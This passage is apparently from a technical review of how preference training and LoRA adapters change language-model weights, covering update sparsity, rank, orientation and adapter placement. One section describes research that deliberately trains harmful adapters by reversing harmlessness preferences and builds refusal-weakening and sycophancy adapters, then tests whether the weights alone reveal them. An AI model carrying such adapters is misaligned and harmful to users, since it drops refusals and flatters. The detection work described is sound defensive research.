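Even if rounding creates the zeros, their positions might still be informative. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different random seeds and found that about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, against 37% expected by chance. They then compared a DPO model with one trained by PRIME, a reinforcement learning method for mathematics. Of the weights that DPO had changed, 59% had also changed under PRIME, against 23% expected by chance.

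Zhu and colleagues found that training had changed similar sets of weights in five models that different teams had trained from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. They compared runs using the Jaccard overlap, the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. For the query matrix in one middle layer, the overlap averaged 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. If each run changed 60% of the weights, an overlap of 0.58 would mean that 73% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 60% by chance. The changes formed stripes, mostly along rows in the query, key and value matrices and along columns in the attention output matrix.

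Since the runs used different data and algorithms, the footprint must depend a good deal on the starting model. Rounding may be part of the reason. All the runs start with the same weights, and small weights cross a rounding boundary most easily, so the same small weights should tend to change each time. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than expected by chance. A better baseline would be the overlap expected among weights of the same size.

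Two runs can also change the same weights in unrelated ways. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but are perpendicular. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two pairs of models trained with checkable rewards. Within each pair, the updates were nearly perpendicular in almost every layer.

In one of their 7-billion-parameter pairs, many of the same weights changed in both models, but the changes themselves had little in common. Training changed 14.3% of the weights in one model and 23.3% in the other, so about 3.3% would have changed in both by chance. The actual share was 11.5%. In almost half of these shared positions, the weight moved in opposite directions in the two models, about as often as expected by chance.

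Wu and colleagues use these conflicting directions to explain why such models are hard to merge. Averaging the weights of that pair produced a model that scored 63.0 on a mathematics benchmark, below both parents (72.5 and 80.1) and the original model (71.5). Averaging two supervised fine-tuned models gave 71.9, slightly above the better parent. But conflicting directions cannot be the whole explanation. A mathematics model and a programming model disagreed in sign on only about a tenth of their shared positions, yet their average scored 15.2 on a programming test, compared with 36.6 for the programming model alone.

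A map of which weights changed may mostly reflect the model that training started from, so it may not show where a behaviour is located. If training for harmlessness and training for mathematics change the same weights, that does not mean those weights handle both.

### A sparse update can have full rank

An update that changes few weights can still have high rank. If fine-tuning changed only the diagonal of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it would alter one weight in 4,096, but the update would have the maximum rank. A rank-1 adapter, by contrast, can change every weight along a single pair of directions. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices in the DPO version of Tülu 3 had on average 99.8% of the maximum rank. They concluded that training changes a small set of weights, but that these changes span almost the whole space available to each matrix.

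That conclusion is based on ordinary rank, and rounding alone could produce the result. If training made an exactly rank-1 change and the software then rounded every weight to bfloat16, the stored difference would probably have nearly full rank, because the rounding errors would depend on the individual original weights and follow no low-rank pattern. The 99.8% figure is therefore compatible with an update in which a few directions account for most of the change.

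Stable rank gives a better idea of the spread. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, measured it after training all the weights of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests, using supervised examples of refusals rather than preference pairs. In most layers it was between about 40 and 100, far below the roughly 1,000 of random noise but well above a handful of directions.

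### Comparing whole weights instead of their difference

Another approach is to compare SVDs of the whole weight matrix before and after training. This can show how large a change is relative to the original weights, while an SVD of ΔW shows only its absolute size. Suppose the original matrix is diag(100, 1) and training adds diag(1, 0.5). An SVD of the update ranks the first direction higher because its change is twice as large, but comparing the whole matrices shows that the first singular value grew by 1% and the second by 50%.

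He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, compared whole matrices mainly for instruction tuning and for distillation, which trains a smaller model on a stronger model's written reasoning. They report two regularities. Training multiplied the main singular values by nearly the same factor α throughout the model, apart from a larger factor for the attention output matrices in the reasoning models. It also rotated the input and output singular vectors in nearly the same way. If the original matrix is UΣVᵀ, the trained one is approximately

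(UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

where Q is the shared rotation. They report the same patterns for some reinforcement learning methods, but their experiments do not isolate preference training.

To test which part carries the learned skills, they then replaced the singular values of an instruction-tuned mathematics model with rescaled values from its base model. Its score on grade-school mathematics barely changed, from 85.1 to 85.6, while its score on a harder mathematics test fell from 65.5 to 61.7. The model therefore kept most of its learned skills without its new singular values, which suggests that the singular vectors carry them.

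The shared rotation is harder to interpret, because almost any small change can produce one. For example, adding 0.4 to the top-right entry of diag(10, 9) changes the singular values by less than half a percent, but turns the output vectors by 10.3 degrees and the input vectors by 11.5 degrees. The vectors turn this far because the two singular values are close together, as neighbouring singular values in a large matrix usually are. He and Cao's control was a related model with different pretraining, so its weights differ from the base model's for reasons other than fine-tuning. Random noise of the same size as the real update would be a better control.

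The same problem affects their other test. When they undid the rotation on the output side of the attention matrices and kept it on the input side, accuracy fell to zero. Applying the input side's rotation to the output side restored most of the lost accuracy. This shows that a matrix depends on its input and output vectors matching, but not that the rotation holds what the model learned, since mismatching the vectors would damage any matrix whose vectors had turned far enough.

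### Whether training avoids the main directions of the original weights

Zhu and colleagues use whole-weight comparisons to make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning steers away from the principal directions of the original matrix (the singular directions with the largest singular values). Their explanation has three parts, which they call gates.

The first gate limits the size of each step. In reinforcement learning on a model's own answers, an update can shift the probabilities of those answers only a little. If this shift is at most K and the curvature along the update (how sharply the probabilities respond to the weights) is at least μ, then a small step changes the weights by at most about √(2K/μ). The derivation assumes that the model is trained on answers it has just generated, so it does not directly apply to DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

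The second gate is the structure that pretraining has left in the weights. Zhu and colleagues argue that this structure steers the limited step away from the principal directions and into ones where changes affect the model's behaviour less. The third gate is bfloat16 rounding, which hides the smallest changes and makes the update look sparse.

Much of their evidence concerns the second gate. They approximated each original matrix using only its largest singular components, and called the positions with the largest values in that approximation its principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed fewer of these weights than chance would predict. It also rotated the top singular directions less than supervised fine-tuning did, and left the singular values almost unchanged.

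Each of these findings has a simpler possible explanation. Principal weights tend to be large, and large weights need a larger update before their stored value changes, so rounding could make training appear to avoid them. A standard theorem that Zhu and colleagues cite limits how far an update of a given size can rotate the top directions. Reinforcement learning might rotate them less only because it makes smaller changes.

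In one intervention, Zhu and colleagues rearranged some layers without altering what they computed, by rotating the value and attention output matrices or shuffling the attention heads. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. This confirms that which weights training changes depends on how the original weights are arranged. But shuffling heads would reduce the overlap even if training still changed the same heads in their new positions, so the result is better evidence about the coordinates of the changes than about their directions.

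In the second, they trained only chosen weights. Progress was slowest when they trained only the half of the weights they classed as principal. Training the non-principal weights plus the smallest ones, about 70% of the total, came close to unrestricted training. This is the best evidence for their account, although rounding may also have slowed the run limited to principal weights.

For preference training, the paper examined one DPO model and one SimPO model, both trained from Llama 3 8B Instruct mainly to follow instructions. In both, the top directions rotated only slightly and the changes again avoided the principal weights. This makes the pattern plausible for preference training, but the evidence is two models from one starting point, and neither was part of the interventions.

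### Whether an adapter stands in for full fine-tuning

Many studies of preference training decompose adapters of rank 8 or 16, which can't closely approximate an update like the one Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured. The first singular direction has the largest share of an update's energy, and that share is one divided by the stable rank. With a stable rank of 40, the best rank-8 approximation therefore keeps at most 20% of the energy, and the best rank-16 approximation at most 40%. With a stable rank of 100, the limits are 8% and 16%.

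Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained rank-1 adapters, attached only to the MLPs, on the same refusals. The resulting models were about as safe as those with every weight trained, and they kept more of their reasoning ability. Much of the full update was apparently unnecessary for refusing the harmful requests in the test. But this result doesn't show which part of the full update caused its refusals, since the adapter may produce refusals in a different way.

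Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found a direct sign that LoRA and full fine-tuning reach different solutions. They decomposed the whole weight matrices before and after training and looked for "intruder dimensions", new singular vectors that resemble none of the original ones. Such a vector can still lie in the space the original vectors span. For example, in 4,096 dimensions, an equal mixture of all the original vectors has a cosine of only 1/64 with each of them.

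Among the ten largest singular directions of each matrix, many were new directions, called intruders, after adapter training, and almost none were after full fine-tuning. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, intruders appeared in adapters up to at least rank 256 but not in a rank-2,048 adapter trained on mathematics. The tasks were supervised, such as classification, code, mathematics and instruction following, so the finding still needs to be tested on preference pairs. *The Intruder Threshold* (2026) describes the finding as widely replicated and examines how strong an update has to be before an intruder appears. Strength matters because a new direction can rank near the top of the whole matrix only if it is large enough relative to the original ones.

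These large directions affected what the model forgot more than what it learned. Shuttleworth and colleagues shrank only the top intruder in each matrix. In one mathematics model, shrinking these intruders to 30% of their size lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and removed a third of the forgetting, measured on other material. Shrinking original directions of similar size made forgetting worse. So when an adapter's largest directions are intruders, their size is a poor guide to their importance for the new skill, and full fine-tuning may produce no equivalent directions.

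The training method also affects how an adapter spreads its changes. Liu and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for eight Llama and Qwen models on mathematics. Under reinforcement learning, effective rank fell during training at every learning rate they tried, so the update became concentrated in fewer directions. Under supervised fine-tuning, effective rank rose at moderate learning rates after about 25 steps. At low learning rates, reinforcement learning also rotated the adapter's output directions much faster than supervised fine-tuning did.

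To find the cause, they changed supervised fine-tuning into reinforcement learning in stages. First they replaced the supervised answers with correct answers that the model had written itself, and the adapters still behaved much as they had under supervised fine-tuning. Next they included wrong answers and weighted each answer by its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The adapters then behaved as they did under reinforcement learning. Switching to fresh answers and the full reinforcement learning method made little further difference. Subtracting the average was therefore the decisive step. In Liu and colleagues' theoretical model, this subtraction cancels much of the gradient shared by answers to the same prompt, which may explain why it had this effect.

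DPO similarly gives the two answers in a pair equal and opposite weights, just as subtracting the average from rewards of 1 and 0 gives +½ and −½. DPO adapters might therefore concentrate their changes in fewer directions than supervised adapters, whatever the preferences are about. Liu and colleagues did not train with DPO, so this is a guess. It could be tested by comparing the effective ranks of an adapter trained with DPO and one trained on the preferred answers alone.

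## Why the changes fall in particular directions

Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) came close to this comparison in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*. They trained rank-32 adapters on the attention matrices of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, using a stronger model's solutions to mathematics problems. The DPO adapter had an average effective rank of 24.5, against about 16 for an adapter trained only on correct solutions. This is the opposite of the guess, but the DPO adapter was trained at a tenth of the learning rate and its update was about 13 times smaller, so the result doesn't settle the question.

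Effective rank measures how many directions an update has but doesn't identify them. In the same experiment, the DPO update and the supervised update were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.06. Ruscio and Thompson use the form of the gradient to explain part of what determines an update's directions.

### The gradient as a sum of outer products

A weight matrix W turns an input vector a into an output Wa. During training, backpropagation computes a second vector for each token, the upstream gradient δ, which records how the loss would respond to a small change in each entry of that output. The gradient for the whole matrix is

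G = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + δ₃a₃ᵀ + …

with one term per token. Each term is an outer product, a matrix of rank 1. Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, used this form to prove that the gradient from n tokens has rank at most n.

Every row of G is a weighted sum of the inputs, and every column is a weighted sum of the upstream gradients. Plain gradient descent subtracts a multiple of G at each step, so the accumulated ΔW has the same structure. The update's directions in the residual stream therefore come from the input activations for a matrix that reads from the stream, and from the upstream gradients for a matrix that writes to it.

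Much of the variance in a trained transformer's activations lies in a few directions. In five base models, Ruscio and Thompson found that the 50 directions with the most variance accounted for 43% to 61% of the total, although the residual streams had thousands of dimensions. Training has to work with these activations whatever the objective, so updates to the matrices that read them should lean towards these high-variance directions.

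Two tokens with inputs (4, 1) and (4, −1) and upstream gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce a gradient matrix with rows (4, 1) and (4, −1). The squared entries in its first column sum to 32, out of 34 for the whole matrix, or 94%. The first axis also holds 94% of the inputs' squared length. The two shares match exactly because the upstream gradients are perpendicular and equally long.

With upstream gradients of (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the rows would be (0, 2) and (0, 0). The large component that the inputs share would cancel, and all the energy would lie along the second axis. The inputs therefore limit which directions the gradient can have, while the upstream gradients determine how much of each direction remains after summing.

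### Measuring the orientation of an update

To measure orientation, Ruscio and Thompson define a relative subspace fraction. For a reading matrix it is

score = (‖ΔWΠ‖² / ‖ΔW‖²) / (k/d)

where Π projects vectors onto a chosen k-dimensional subspace of a stream d wide. The numerator is the share of the update's energy inside the subspace, and k/d is the share that a randomly oriented update would have there. A score of 1 therefore means random orientation. For a writing matrix, the projection goes on the output side, as ΠΔW.

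The analysis uses two main subspaces, each spanned by k = 50 directions. For the input subspace, these are the directions in which a layer's activations vary most on Wikipedia text. For the prediction subspace, they are the stream directions with the largest singular values in the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final stream vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

Across 14 comparisons of a fine-tuned checkpoint with its base model, the query and key updates averaged 2.08 in the input subspace, ranging from 1.22 to 3.14. The updates to the writing matrices averaged 1.10 in the prediction subspace. In all seven base models, the query and key updates aligned more closely with the input subspace than with the other subspaces tested.

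Only seven of the 14 checkpoints count as preference-trained. Four were trained with DPO and three with ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised training. The other seven count as supervised, although four of them are Llama and Qwen assistants whose developers also used preference training. The averages therefore describe post-training in general.

Isolating the DPO stage raised OLMo 2's query and key score to 2.67, but it also raised the scores of the model's writing matrices, from 1.11 to 1.29 in the prediction subspace and from 1.33 to 1.70 in the input subspace. The increase is therefore not specific to the query and key matrices.

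Most of each update still lies outside the input subspace. At one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the input subspace held 44% of the activation variance but only 3.1% of the energy of the query and key updates. If the updates had followed the activations, the score there would have been about 36 instead of 2.5. In all six comparisons where Ruscio and Thompson checked this, the update energy in the subspace was between 3% and 8% of what the activations would predict.

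The exact scores also depend on how one measures the activations. For a supervised Mistral model, the score was 2.22 with Wikipedia text and 3.26 with conversations between people and assistants. Separate runs on Wikipedia text gave 1.77 and 2.59 for the same checkpoint. Ruscio and Thompson advise comparing scores only within a single run.

### How Adam weakens the concentration

Part of the gap between activations and updates arises because the Adam optimiser rescales each weight's gradient separately. Adam divides the average gradient by its recent typical size, so weights with large past gradients get a smaller effective learning rate (*Navigating LLM Valley*, 2026).

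At the first step, Adam's division leaves little more than the sign of each entry. In the two-token example, it would turn the rows (4, 1) and (4, −1) into (1, 1) and (1, −1), times the learning rate. The first axis's share of the energy would then fall from 94% to 50%, which is what a random orientation would give.

Ruscio and Thompson measured the effect in Pythia-410M, a small open model. They divided the share of energy in the input subspace by the share of activation variance there, so a value of 1 means the gradient follows the activations. In continued training on Wikipedia text, the ratio was 1.01 for the raw gradient and 0.64 for Adam's step. In supervised fine-tuning and DPO, it fell from 0.71 for the raw gradient to 0.31 for Adam's step. Adam therefore weakened the concentration considerably without removing it.

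For the finished models, the same ratio was between 0.03 and 0.08, another four to nine times lower than for Adam's steps in the small model's fine-tuning. Ruscio and Thompson attribute this larger shortfall to the optimiser too, but they measured its effect over only 128 steps, not a full run, so some other cause may contribute.

Adam can also spread an update over more directions, so a low-rank gradient need not produce a low-rank step. *Bi-Phase Training* (2026) shows that the rank of an average of past gradients cannot exceed the sum of their ranks, but that dividing each entry separately removes this limit.

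The query, key and value matrices of a layer all receive the same inputs, so the inputs cannot explain every difference in the scores either. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, the query and key updates scored 3.14 on average, but the value updates scored 1.37. During the last part of Pythia-410M's pretraining, the query updates scored 5.04 and the key updates 1.57. The differences between these matrices must come from the upstream gradients or from how the optimiser treats them.

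Cancellation may explain some of the gap between queries and keys. Attention depends only on the differences between a query's match scores, so the gradients on those scores sum to zero. Apart from the effects of token position, any component that all the inputs share therefore cancels out of the key matrix's gradient, as it did in the example with opposite upstream gradients.

### Why the writing matrices score near chance

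When a model trains on predicting the next token, the upstream gradient at the end of the network is

δ = W_Uᵀ(p − e)

where W_U is the unembedding, p lists the model's probabilities for every token, and e has a 1 for the correct token and zeros elsewhere. This is a weighted sum of token vectors in which the correct token usually has the largest weight. Katz and colleagues describe the effect on an MLP as "imprint and shift". A training step adds or subtracts copies of the inputs in the first matrix and shifts the second matrix's output towards the vector of the target token.

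One might therefore expect updates to the writing matrices to concentrate in the prediction subspace. Something similar happened early in Pythia-410M's pretraining, when the score, measured on the matrices rather than their updates, rose from 1.00 at step 16 to 2.52 at step 1,000. It then fell to 1.30 by the final step, 143,000.

The upstream gradients followed a similar course. The overlap between their 50 main directions and the prediction subspace fell from 0.24 at step 1,000 to 0.105 at the end, where chance is 0.049. At the end, those 50 directions still held 26% of the gradients' variance, about five times what an even spread would give. The gradients therefore remained concentrated, but mostly outside the prediction subspace. Fine-tuning may likewise have changed the writing matrices in particular directions outside that subspace, rather than in random ones, despite their score of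 1.10.

Ruscio, Khedouri and Thompson's later explanation, in which the gradients point in different directions, fits DPO better than the one in an earlier version of their paper, *Where Pretraining writes and Alignment reads* (2026). In that version, they argued that next-token prediction sends a sharp signal towards one correct token, while preference training usually adds little signal of that kind. But DPO's loss is computed from the log-probabilities of the tokens in the two answers. At every token, its upstream gradient has the same p − e form as in supervised fine-tuning, multiplied by a weight for the pair and reversed in sign for the rejected answer, so it is just as sharp.

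The prediction subspace still affects what a model outputs. Ruscio and colleagues built directions from the unembedding vectors of related words, such as the names of capital cities, and halved the writing matrices' output along them. This lowered the probability of the correct word from 0.71 to 0.25 in the DPO version of Tülu 3, while edits along random directions had almost no effect. The same edit did almost nothing in the DPO version of OLMo 2. The experiment tested factual completions, so it is weak evidence about preferences, but the Tülu 3 result shows that directions in which fine-tuning made no unusually large change can still strongly affect the output.

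### The same orientation without preference training

If activations cause the high query and key scores, training without preferences should produce high scores too. Between steps 128,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M's pretraining, when the model was learning only to predict text, the query and key updates scored 3.30, higher than all 14 fine-tuned checkpoints. Four models fine-tuned to match search queries or similar sentences, a task with no written answers, scored between 1.28 and 1.92.

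Ruscio and Thompson also compared training objectives from a common starting point. They gave the final Pythia-410M checkpoint 64 steps of supervised fine-tuning, then trained three copies for 128 steps each. They trained one on Wikipedia text, one on the preferred answers from a preference dataset, and one with DPO on the preferred and rejected answers. They repeated this with three random seeds and kept the weights in 32-bit precision, so bfloat16 rounding cannot have produced the result.

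Under all three objectives, query and key updates were enriched in the input subspace, while updates to the writing matrices were near chance in the prediction subspace. The copy trained on Wikipedia text had the strongest enrichment, but Ruscio and Thompson caution that this may be partly because they also used Wikipedia text to find the input subspace.

A more serious weakness is that the model had hardly begun to learn the preferences in the DPO run. Training covered only 256 pairs, and on held-out pairs the gap between the preferred and rejected answers moved in the right direction only 46% to 56% of the time, which is about chance. The run shows what updates from the DPO loss look like, but successful preference training might produce further changes that 128 steps could not reveal.

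Even so, a high query and key score is not enough to identify preference learning, because training on example answers or on more text can also produce one. The set of changed weights is not enough either, since Zhu and colleagues found it to be similar across reinforcement learning runs with different data. The score's rise to 2.67 in OLMo 2 hints that a DPO stage can orient its changes more strongly than the supervised stage before it, but Tülu 3 shows no such rise.

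Two updates could also score 2 in the same input subspace and still be perpendicular, just as two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways. To distinguish preference training from other training, one would have to compare the directions of the updates.

### Adapters and their random starting directions

Comparing directions is harder with adapters, because their input directions depend heavily on chance. Since B starts at zero and A with random numbers, one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η leaves A unchanged. With s as the adapter's scale, the update is

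ΔW = −ηs² · G AᵀA

Multiplying the gradient G by AᵀA leaves its output side unchanged but restricts its input side to the r directions that A happened to start with. A also changes later, though often slowly.

Nikolich and colleagues trained the same supervised adapter from two random seeds and compared the largest singular directions in each matrix. The output vectors had an average cosine of 0.99, while the input vectors had a cosine of only 0.07. The two adapters still behaved alike, and averaging them did not appreciably increase the loss.

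Nikolich and colleagues' comparison of DPO with supervised methods supports Ruscio and Thompson less strongly than it appears to. The top input vectors had cosines of 0.66 to 0.70 and the top output vectors only 0.11, which could mean that the methods respond to the same activations but do different things with them. However, the adapters started from the same random A, which could by itself make the input vectors agree. The disagreement can't all be attributed to DPO's loss either, because a tenfold change in learning rate was enough to reduce the cosine between two supervised updates to about 0.55.

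Swapping which matrix starts at zero reverses the asymmetry. Liu and colleagues found that the output directions usually rotated more during training when B started at zero, and the input directions rotated more when A did. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (2024) reports a similar reversal in a smaller language model. With the usual starting values, an adapter hardly needs to learn its input directions. According to *LoRA-DA* (2025), earlier experiments found that freezing A at its random values had little effect on final accuracy. So the input side of an adapter's update is weak evidence about what the training objective favoured, unless adapters are compared across several seeds.

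### Training one group of matrices at a time

The scores show where unrestricted training puts its changes. To test whether learning depends on those places, Ruscio and Thompson restricted where adapters could go. They trained one adapter set on the query and key matrices, one on the writing matrices, one on the value matrices and the MLP's input matrices, and one on all of them. They chose ranks that gave each set the same number of trainable parameters, used the same supervised data throughout, and ran each set with two seeds.

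Training only the query and key matrices achieved about 83% of the reduction in held-out loss that training everything did. Training only the writing matrices, or only the value and MLP input matrices, matched training everything. So the query and key matrices, which had the most strongly oriented updates, were the least effective group to train alone.

One reason for the 83% may be that the query and key group is the only one without an MLP matrix. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which adapters on the attention matrices did worse than adapters on the MLPs, even when both had about 250 million parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters did not improve the results. The shortfall may therefore have little to do with reading and writing.

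Ruscio and Thompson also made matching edits to the reading and writing matrices of one layer and measured the attention scores in later layers. The reading edits changed those scores 0.93 to 0.97 times as much as the writing edits did. This similar response to either kind of edit may help explain why one group can substitute for another. However, the edits had equal nominal strength and did not necessarily change the weights by equal amounts.

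Other experiments suggest that placement matters more than this test implies. In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) estimated how much gradient energy an adapter on each matrix would receive at the start of training, then trained only one adapter, on the matrix where they expected it to help most. It had 0.7% of the usual number of trainable parameters, but did better on average across instruction following, mathematics, coding and conversation than adapters spread through the model. They chose the location from gradients before training, so the result does not show that ordinary training would make its largest changes there.

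For refusals, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that an adapter on the up matrices alone gave the best balance between safety and reasoning ability, often matching adapters on the whole MLP. An adapter on the down matrices alone did noticeably worse. Ruscio and Thompson's writing-only set also included the attention output matrices, and they measured supervised loss instead of refusals, so the two results can both be right. Neither experiment used preference pairs, so they don't show whether preference learning can move between groups of matrices as easily as supervised learning did.

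## How updates for helpfulness and harmlessness differ

Training copies of the same model on different preferences is one way to find out what the preferences contribute to an update. If everything else stays the same, their updates should share whatever comes from the starting model and the optimiser, and any differences should come from the preferences.

### Comparing matched updates

Researchers usually compare whole updates by flattening each one into a single long vector. The cosine between two such vectors is 1 if the updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. For larger collections, principal component analysis finds the direction along which the updates vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. This is equivalent to subtracting the average update from each one and applying SVD to a matrix with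 one update per row.

Subtraction is most useful when the preferences are opposites. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in every pair gives a dataset that teaches the reverse preference. One can write the updates from the original and the swapped data as

τ₊ = c + d and τ₋ = c − d

where c is the average of the two. It contains the changes that training makes whichever way the preferences point, and subtracting one update from the other removes it. If the two updates are equally long, c accounts for a share (1 + cosine)/2 of the energy of each.

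With DPO, c starts at zero because swapping the preferred and rejected answers exactly reverses the gradient while the model is still identical to the reference. The first steps are therefore opposite. After that the two models differ, so their gradients are no longer exact opposites and c can grow.

### Thirty-eight adapters on one base model

Paul deliberately trained harmful adapters by swapping preferences, then tested whether the weights alone were enough to identify which preference the training had reversed. All the adapters had rank 8 and covered only the query and value matrices in the 28 layers of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

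| Group | Adapters | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | Supervised fine-tuning on preferred answers, with varied seeds |
| Reversed harmlessness | 8 | DPO for 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Reversed helpfulness | 6 | DPO for 50 to 2,000 steps |
| Weakened refusals | 6 | Built from activation differences, without training |
| Sycophancy | 4 | Built from activation differences, without training |
| Older adapters | 4 | DPO, from an earlier trial |

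The two main DPO groups used the same learning rate, random seed and training set size (200 pairs). They differed only in which half of HH-RLHF supplied the swapped pairs.

For each matrix, Paul measured the update's size, its shape (such as its stable rank) and how closely its top output vectors matched those of an average healthy adapter. A logistic regression then classified the adapters from these features. The results are given as AUC, which is the chance that a random adapter from one group gets a higher score than a random adapter from the other. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5 on average.

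In the six-adapter pilot, with four adapters for harmlessness and two for helpfulness, the AUC for telling the two groups apart was 1.00 with shape features and 0.275 with size features. Adapters from the two groups had the same sizes after the same number of training steps, which is better evidence than the low AUC that the objective can't be identified from size.

The low AUC needs careful interpretation, because scoring each adapter with a classifier trained on the others can produce low values even when the features are useless. In the pilot, which had six adapters, such a classifier could rely only on how common each group was among the other five. It would give a held-out harmlessness adapter a 3/5 chance of belonging to the harmlessness group and a held-out helpfulness adapter a 4/5 chance, so the AUC would be exactly 0. Paul interprets the pilot's score of 0.00 for the query matrices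 as a real signal with its sign reversed, but the scoring method could also explain it.

In the main experiment, the full set of features gave an AUC of 1.00 in all six pairwise comparisons of the healthy, reversed-harmlessness, reversed-helpfulness and weakened-refusal groups. The average coefficient of direction features was ten times that of shape features and thirty times that of size features, but these averages are only comparable if all the features are on the same scale.

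The hardest comparison was between the two reversed preferences. The query matrices alone gave an AUC of 0.50, the value matrices 0.83, and both together 1.00. Paul concludes that the query matrices show that something changed and the value matrices show what changed. But the test set contained only five adapters, presumably three from one group and two from the other. That leaves six pairs to rank, so 0.83 means five pairs were ranked correctly and 0.50 means three were. The 95% intervals, 0.25 to 1.00 for the value matrices and 0.00 to 1.00 for the query matrices, are too wide to establish a difference between them. A random ranking would give even the perfect score one time in ten.

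The principal component analysis avoids the tiny test set by using all the DPO adapters at once, each as a vector of about 352 million numbers. The first component accounted for 20.6% of the variance and separated the two reversed preferences perfectly. The second had a correlation of 0.59 with the number of training steps and did not separate the preferences. Paul had expected the first component to reflect training length. The paper gives the number of adapters in this analysis as 14 in one place and 18 in another. The larger number probably includes the four older adapters, and it fits the reported p-values better.

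The first component had almost no correlation with the number of steps (−0.06), but it could still depend on training length. For example, three harmlessness adapters might score 1, 2 and 3 on it after 50, 150 and 300 steps, while three helpfulness adapters score −1, −2 and −3. Longer training would move the two groups away from zero in opposite directions, so the correlation across all six would be zero.

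### Preference, dataset or training run

The groups clearly differ, but not necessarily because of the preferences. The healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the harmful ones from DPO, so a classifier could separate them by training method alone. The seeds differed too, though Nikolich and colleagues found that an adapter's top output vectors hardly depend on the seed. DPO adapters trained on unswapped pairs would have been a better control.

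The two DPO groups use the same method but different data, with provocative prompts for harmlessness and ordinary requests for helpfulness. Training on these two sets of data might well produce different updates even if the preferred answers had been chosen at random.

The small training sets make this worse. Each step used 8 pairs, so one pass through the 200 pairs took 25 steps, and the longest runs made 80 passes. Because the seed and the data stayed fixed, the adapters within a group are nearly snapshots of a single run. The first component may therefore separate one run from another. One could test this by training on several separate samples of 200 harmlessness pairs and checking whether the resulting adapters group together.

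Weights can reveal facts about training data. Han and colleagues achieved an AUC of 0.90 when predicting attributes of the faces used to train image-model adapters, but their best result was only 0.61 for Llama-3.2-3B adapters trained on text expressing particular emotions. The perfect scores on a closely related model may therefore mean that the task was easy, a possibility Paul also raises.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) partly addresses this problem. It examines whether a platform could screen uploaded image-model adapters without generating illegal images. The adapters used to train the classifier all have harmless subjects, such as groups of plants and animals, and come from varied training recipes, so the classifier is less likely to succeed by recognising a recipe instead of a subject.

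### From the weights to harmful answers

Paul also tested the adapters on 330 harmful instructions. The reversed-harmlessness adapters complied with 26.6% of them on average, compared with 11.2% for the healthy adapters. Compliance rose with training and levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. The reversed-helpfulness adapters complied with 15.3%, and longer training did not reliably raise that figure.

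Across 24 healthy and DPO adapters, the classifier's estimated probability that an adapter had drifted from healthy training had a rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance. Nearly all the estimates were close to either 0.001 or 0.999, so the correlation mostly reflects the gap between two clusters. The reversed-helpfulness adapters were in the upper cluster even though they showed only slightly more harmful compliance than the healthy ones. The estimate is therefore a better guide to how an adapter was trained than to its level of harmful compliance.

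Within the reversed-harmlessness group, the size of the update correlated with compliance at about 0.99 (rank correlation). Both rise with the number of training steps, so size may only reflect training length. Size is not useful for telling these adapters apart from healthy ones. In an earlier trial, norms and ranks after 600 DPO steps were within 4% of the healthy average, even though behaviour had diverged the most by then.

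A classifier trained on healthy and DPO adapters failed on adapters that Paul built without training. Paul made these by writing differences between activations on contrasting prompts directly into the adapter matrices. The classifier gave every one of them a lower drift score than every DPO adapter, an AUC of 0.00. Paul attributes this to the two methods changing the weights in opposite directions, but a simpler explanation is that the built adapters lack the pattern DPO leaves.

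The built adapters also broke the model, which produced repetitive nonsense at every strength tested. An automatic safety classifier marked 99.4% of this output as unsafe, but GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. A platform should not rely on a detector trained only on DPO adapters, but this experiment doesn't show how well such a detector would work on working adapters from other methods.

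### The comparison with activations

Paul also trained probes, linear classifiers that take a layer's activations as input, and they identified the reversed preference perfectly at every layer. But the probes' directions hardly matched the output vectors of the weight updates, with a maximum cosine similarity of 0.098 and a mean of 0.015. Paul concludes that weights and activations provide largely independent evidence about the objective.

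The cosines do not support that conclusion, because they compare directions in different spaces. The probes use directions in the residual stream, while the output vectors of a query update lie in query space. Both spaces have 3,072 dimensions in this model, so the cosines can be computed, but the coordinates of one space do not correspond to those of the other. The average absolute cosine between two random directions in 3,072 dimensions is about 0.014, which is close to the reported mean. A better test would compare the probes with the input vectors of the updates, which lie in the residual stream.

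### Adding and subtracting preferences

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, avoided tying each preference to its own dataset. They used a collection in which people had judged answers for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Starting from each of three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, they trained four copies with DPO: towards helpfulness, away from it, towards harmlessness and away from it. Subtracting the weights of opposed copies gives what they call a preference vector:

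φ_helpful = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

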